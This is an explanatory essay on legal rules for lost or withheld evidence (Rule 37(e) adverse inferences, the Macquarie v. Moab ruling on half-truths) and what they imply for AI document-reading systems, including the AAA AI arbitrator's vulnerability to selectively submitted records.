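Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic information, such as deleted emails. *Amended Rule 37(e)* quotes the rule, which applies when a party should have kept the information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the opponent, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". If the party intended to deprive the opponent of the information, the court may presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against that party.

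This presumption is called an adverse inference. Like the reader's scepticism in unraveling, it rests on the idea that people hide evidence because it would hurt them. According to Skadden (2018), a court that finds intent doesn't need separate proof of harm, because the intent implies it.

Unlike the reader in unraveling, the court must first find out why the evidence is missing. Some courts used to allow an adverse inference after negligence alone. The drafting committee rejected this practice in a note that Logikcull quotes, reasoning that carelessly lost information might have helped either side.

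A made-up example shows what a finding of intent adds. Suppose a party's messages are equally likely to be damaging or harmless, and 10% of parties lose them by accident. Of the remaining parties with damaging messages, 30% delete them on purpose. So 37% of parties with damaging messages lose them, compared with 10% of parties with harmless ones.

| What the reader knows | Probability that the messages were damaging |
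|---|---|
| The messages are gone | 79% |
| The party deleted them on purpose | 100% |
| The party lost them by accident | 50% |
| The court found no proof of intent, but detects only a third of deliberate deletions | 74% |

The last row shows the drawback of requiring intent. The court draws no adverse inference in these cases, although the messages were damaging in about three quarters of them. Allman (2020) notes that the requirement has made adverse-inference instructions harder to obtain, and that some people call it the "end of sanctions". Allman (2024) describes the standard as specific intent. Circumstances can help prove this intent. According to *Rule 37(e)*, a court may infer it if another law required the party to keep the records, and the party knew this and normally complied.

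Rule 37(e) doesn't apply if the information still exists somewhere else. If a party has a document and disobeys an order to produce it, other parts of Rule 37 allow the court to treat the disputed facts as proved.

A document-reading system could keep a record of requests and refusals. If a registry shows that a company ran a trial, the system or its user would request the report and note whether the company sent it, refused, reported it lost or denied that it existed. The model could then treat an unexplained refusal as evidence against the company and a credible accidental loss as neutral. The record should include the reason for any refusal, because privacy and trade secrets can be legitimate reasons. Afane and colleagues' checklist treats missing facts as neutral, but a refusal from someone who clearly has the document is much stronger evidence than a gap nobody has asked about.

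Ordinary retrieval involves no such request, so the system has no party to draw the inference against. It also can't question witnesses or examine a company's servers to find out whether a loss was deliberate.

### Silence and half-truths outside court

Most people who choose documents for a model aren't in a lawsuit with its user. US law on statements to investors distinguishes half-truths from pure omissions. The Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored a fuel oil with about 3% sulphur. In 2016, a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% limit for ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

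Moab, an investor, sued under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 10b-5(b), which forbids omitting a material fact if the omission makes "statements made" misleading. A separate regulation required companies to disclose known trends that were likely to affect their business, and Moab argued that a breach of this duty was enough to support its claim. The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that an investor suing under the rule must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. A half-truth, which is true as far as it goes but omits a critical qualification, meets this condition, while a pure omission does not. In the opinion's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, and makes a pure omission if he doesn't tell them about the cake at all.

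The weakness of this rule is that a company can be safer saying nothing. Moab warned that the decision would give companies broad immunity for omitting facts they had to disclose. The Court replied that investors can still sue over half-truths and that the SEC can still enforce its own regulations. A different law also covers required facts missing from the registration statements companies file before selling securities.

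A seller who gives a model five favourable studies without comment has made something close to a pure omission. Adding that "the research shows our drug works" turns it into a half-truth. A system could require every supplier to state what the record contains, such as all the trials the company has run or a selection of them, because that statement, unlike silence, could later be proved false. The model can also turn the seller's silence into a half-truth of its own by answering that "the studies support the drug". It would be more accurate to write that all five studies supplied by the seller support the drug.

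Moab and the US government also made an argument that resembles unraveling in reverse. They argued that reasonable investors know companies must report bad trends, so they take silence to mean that there are none. The Court rejected this as a reading of Rule 10b-5(b), but it may still describe how investors think. A disclosure form for an AI system could create the same problem. A model told that suppliers must list unfavourable documents may treat an empty list as proof that none exist. If nobody enforces the duty, the form could make the model easier to mislead.

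### What a search system would have to add

The legal rules depend, to different degrees, on a known custodian, an opponent with a reason to object, and a sanction. Document-reading systems have these in some settings but not in others:

| Source of the documents | Known custodian | Opponent | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties to a dispute | Yes | Yes | Whatever their contract, rules or court allows |
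| A seller's folder for a buyer | Yes | Usually not | Cancelled sale, or a lawsuit for fraud |
| A company's shared drive | Often, through access records | Rarely | Discipline by the employer |
| The open web | Often not | Not for a particular question | Removal from the search index |

In all four settings, an operator with access to the full documents could log the pool and fetch surrounding text without anyone's cooperation. If the operator is also the curator, someone independent needs to hold the log. A duty of candour, a record of refusals and a statement of completeness depend on an identifiable supplier, so they are of little use on the open web.

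### An AI arbitrator and its record

The American Arbitration Association, a private arbitration provider, already uses AI in the setting where these controls would be easiest to apply. It announced its AI arbitrator in *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) and has since extended it to commercial disputes, according to its *AI Arbitrator* page. Both parties must agree to use it. The AI summarises their submissions, analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite. The association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* describes using retrieval-augmented generation and restricting the models to defined collections of documents.

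Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the parties choose the whole factual record. The claimant files its evidence and arguments, the respondent answers within ten business days, and the claimant may reply within another ten. The AI and the human arbitrator consider only what these submissions contain.

The main safeguard is that each side can submit evidence to counter the other's. The parties can also comment on the AI's summaries of their claims and exhibits before it drafts the award, and they can object to a human arbitrator who isn't impartial. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* explains that the draft cites the record. These citations should help the human arbitrator check the draft.

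These steps are better at catching a misread document than a missing one. The rules contain no procedure for requesting documents from the other side, no power to order their production and no provision for adverse inference. Suppose a builder claims extra payment for delays and keeps daily site logs that the owner has never seen. The builder could submit logs for the 20 days on which the owner caused a delay and leave out the 30 on which its own crew failed to arrive. Every log would be genuine, and even if the AI summarized them perfectly, the human arbitrator would read the same selection.

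The rules leave some room to deal with this. The parties must behave honestly, and the association can stop administering a case if one of them violates its standards of conduct. The association or the human arbitrator also decides what to do in situations the rules don't cover, which could include a request for the missing logs. But the owner would have to suspect that the logs existed and persuade the association or the arbitrator to act.

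A claimant could also take advantage of the order of submissions by saving a selective set of documents for its reply. The reply may include new evidence, but the respondent has no scheduled right to answer it unless there is a counterclaim, and then only on the counterclaim. The respondent might be able to object when it comments on the AI's summaries, but the schedule gives it no further round of evidence.

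The record can also end up with only one side's submissions, because once a respondent has agreed to the process, the case continues even if the respondent files nothing. The duty in Model Rule 3.3(d) can apply to binding arbitration, since the model rules count an arbitrator as a tribunal. But it isn't clear that a case becomes ex parte when the respondent had notice and chose not to respond. The duty also doesn't apply to a claimant without a lawyer.

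After the award, the parties can ask only for clerical, typographical or calculation errors to be corrected. They never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't tell how much the human arbitrator changed. Travers Smith, a law firm, asked whether parties will learn if the human confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the service had not issued an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent.

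The process would be closer to the legal rules if each party could make a few specific document requests and the human arbitrator could see which ones the other side had refused and why. This would add some time and cost to a service whose main attraction is saving both, so it might be best to allow a request only when a party can show that the other side probably has the document.

The association also offers the Resolution Simulator, which it launched in March (American Arbitration Association, 2026). The tool applies the AI arbitrator's reasoning to only one party's submissions and produces a simulated decision. According to *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, the result isn't binding and is meant for planning and settlement. A user who leaves out unfavourable documents will therefore mostly mislead themselves. The greater risk is that they show the simulated decision to the other side during settlement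 talks, as if a neutral arbitrator had seen all the evidence.
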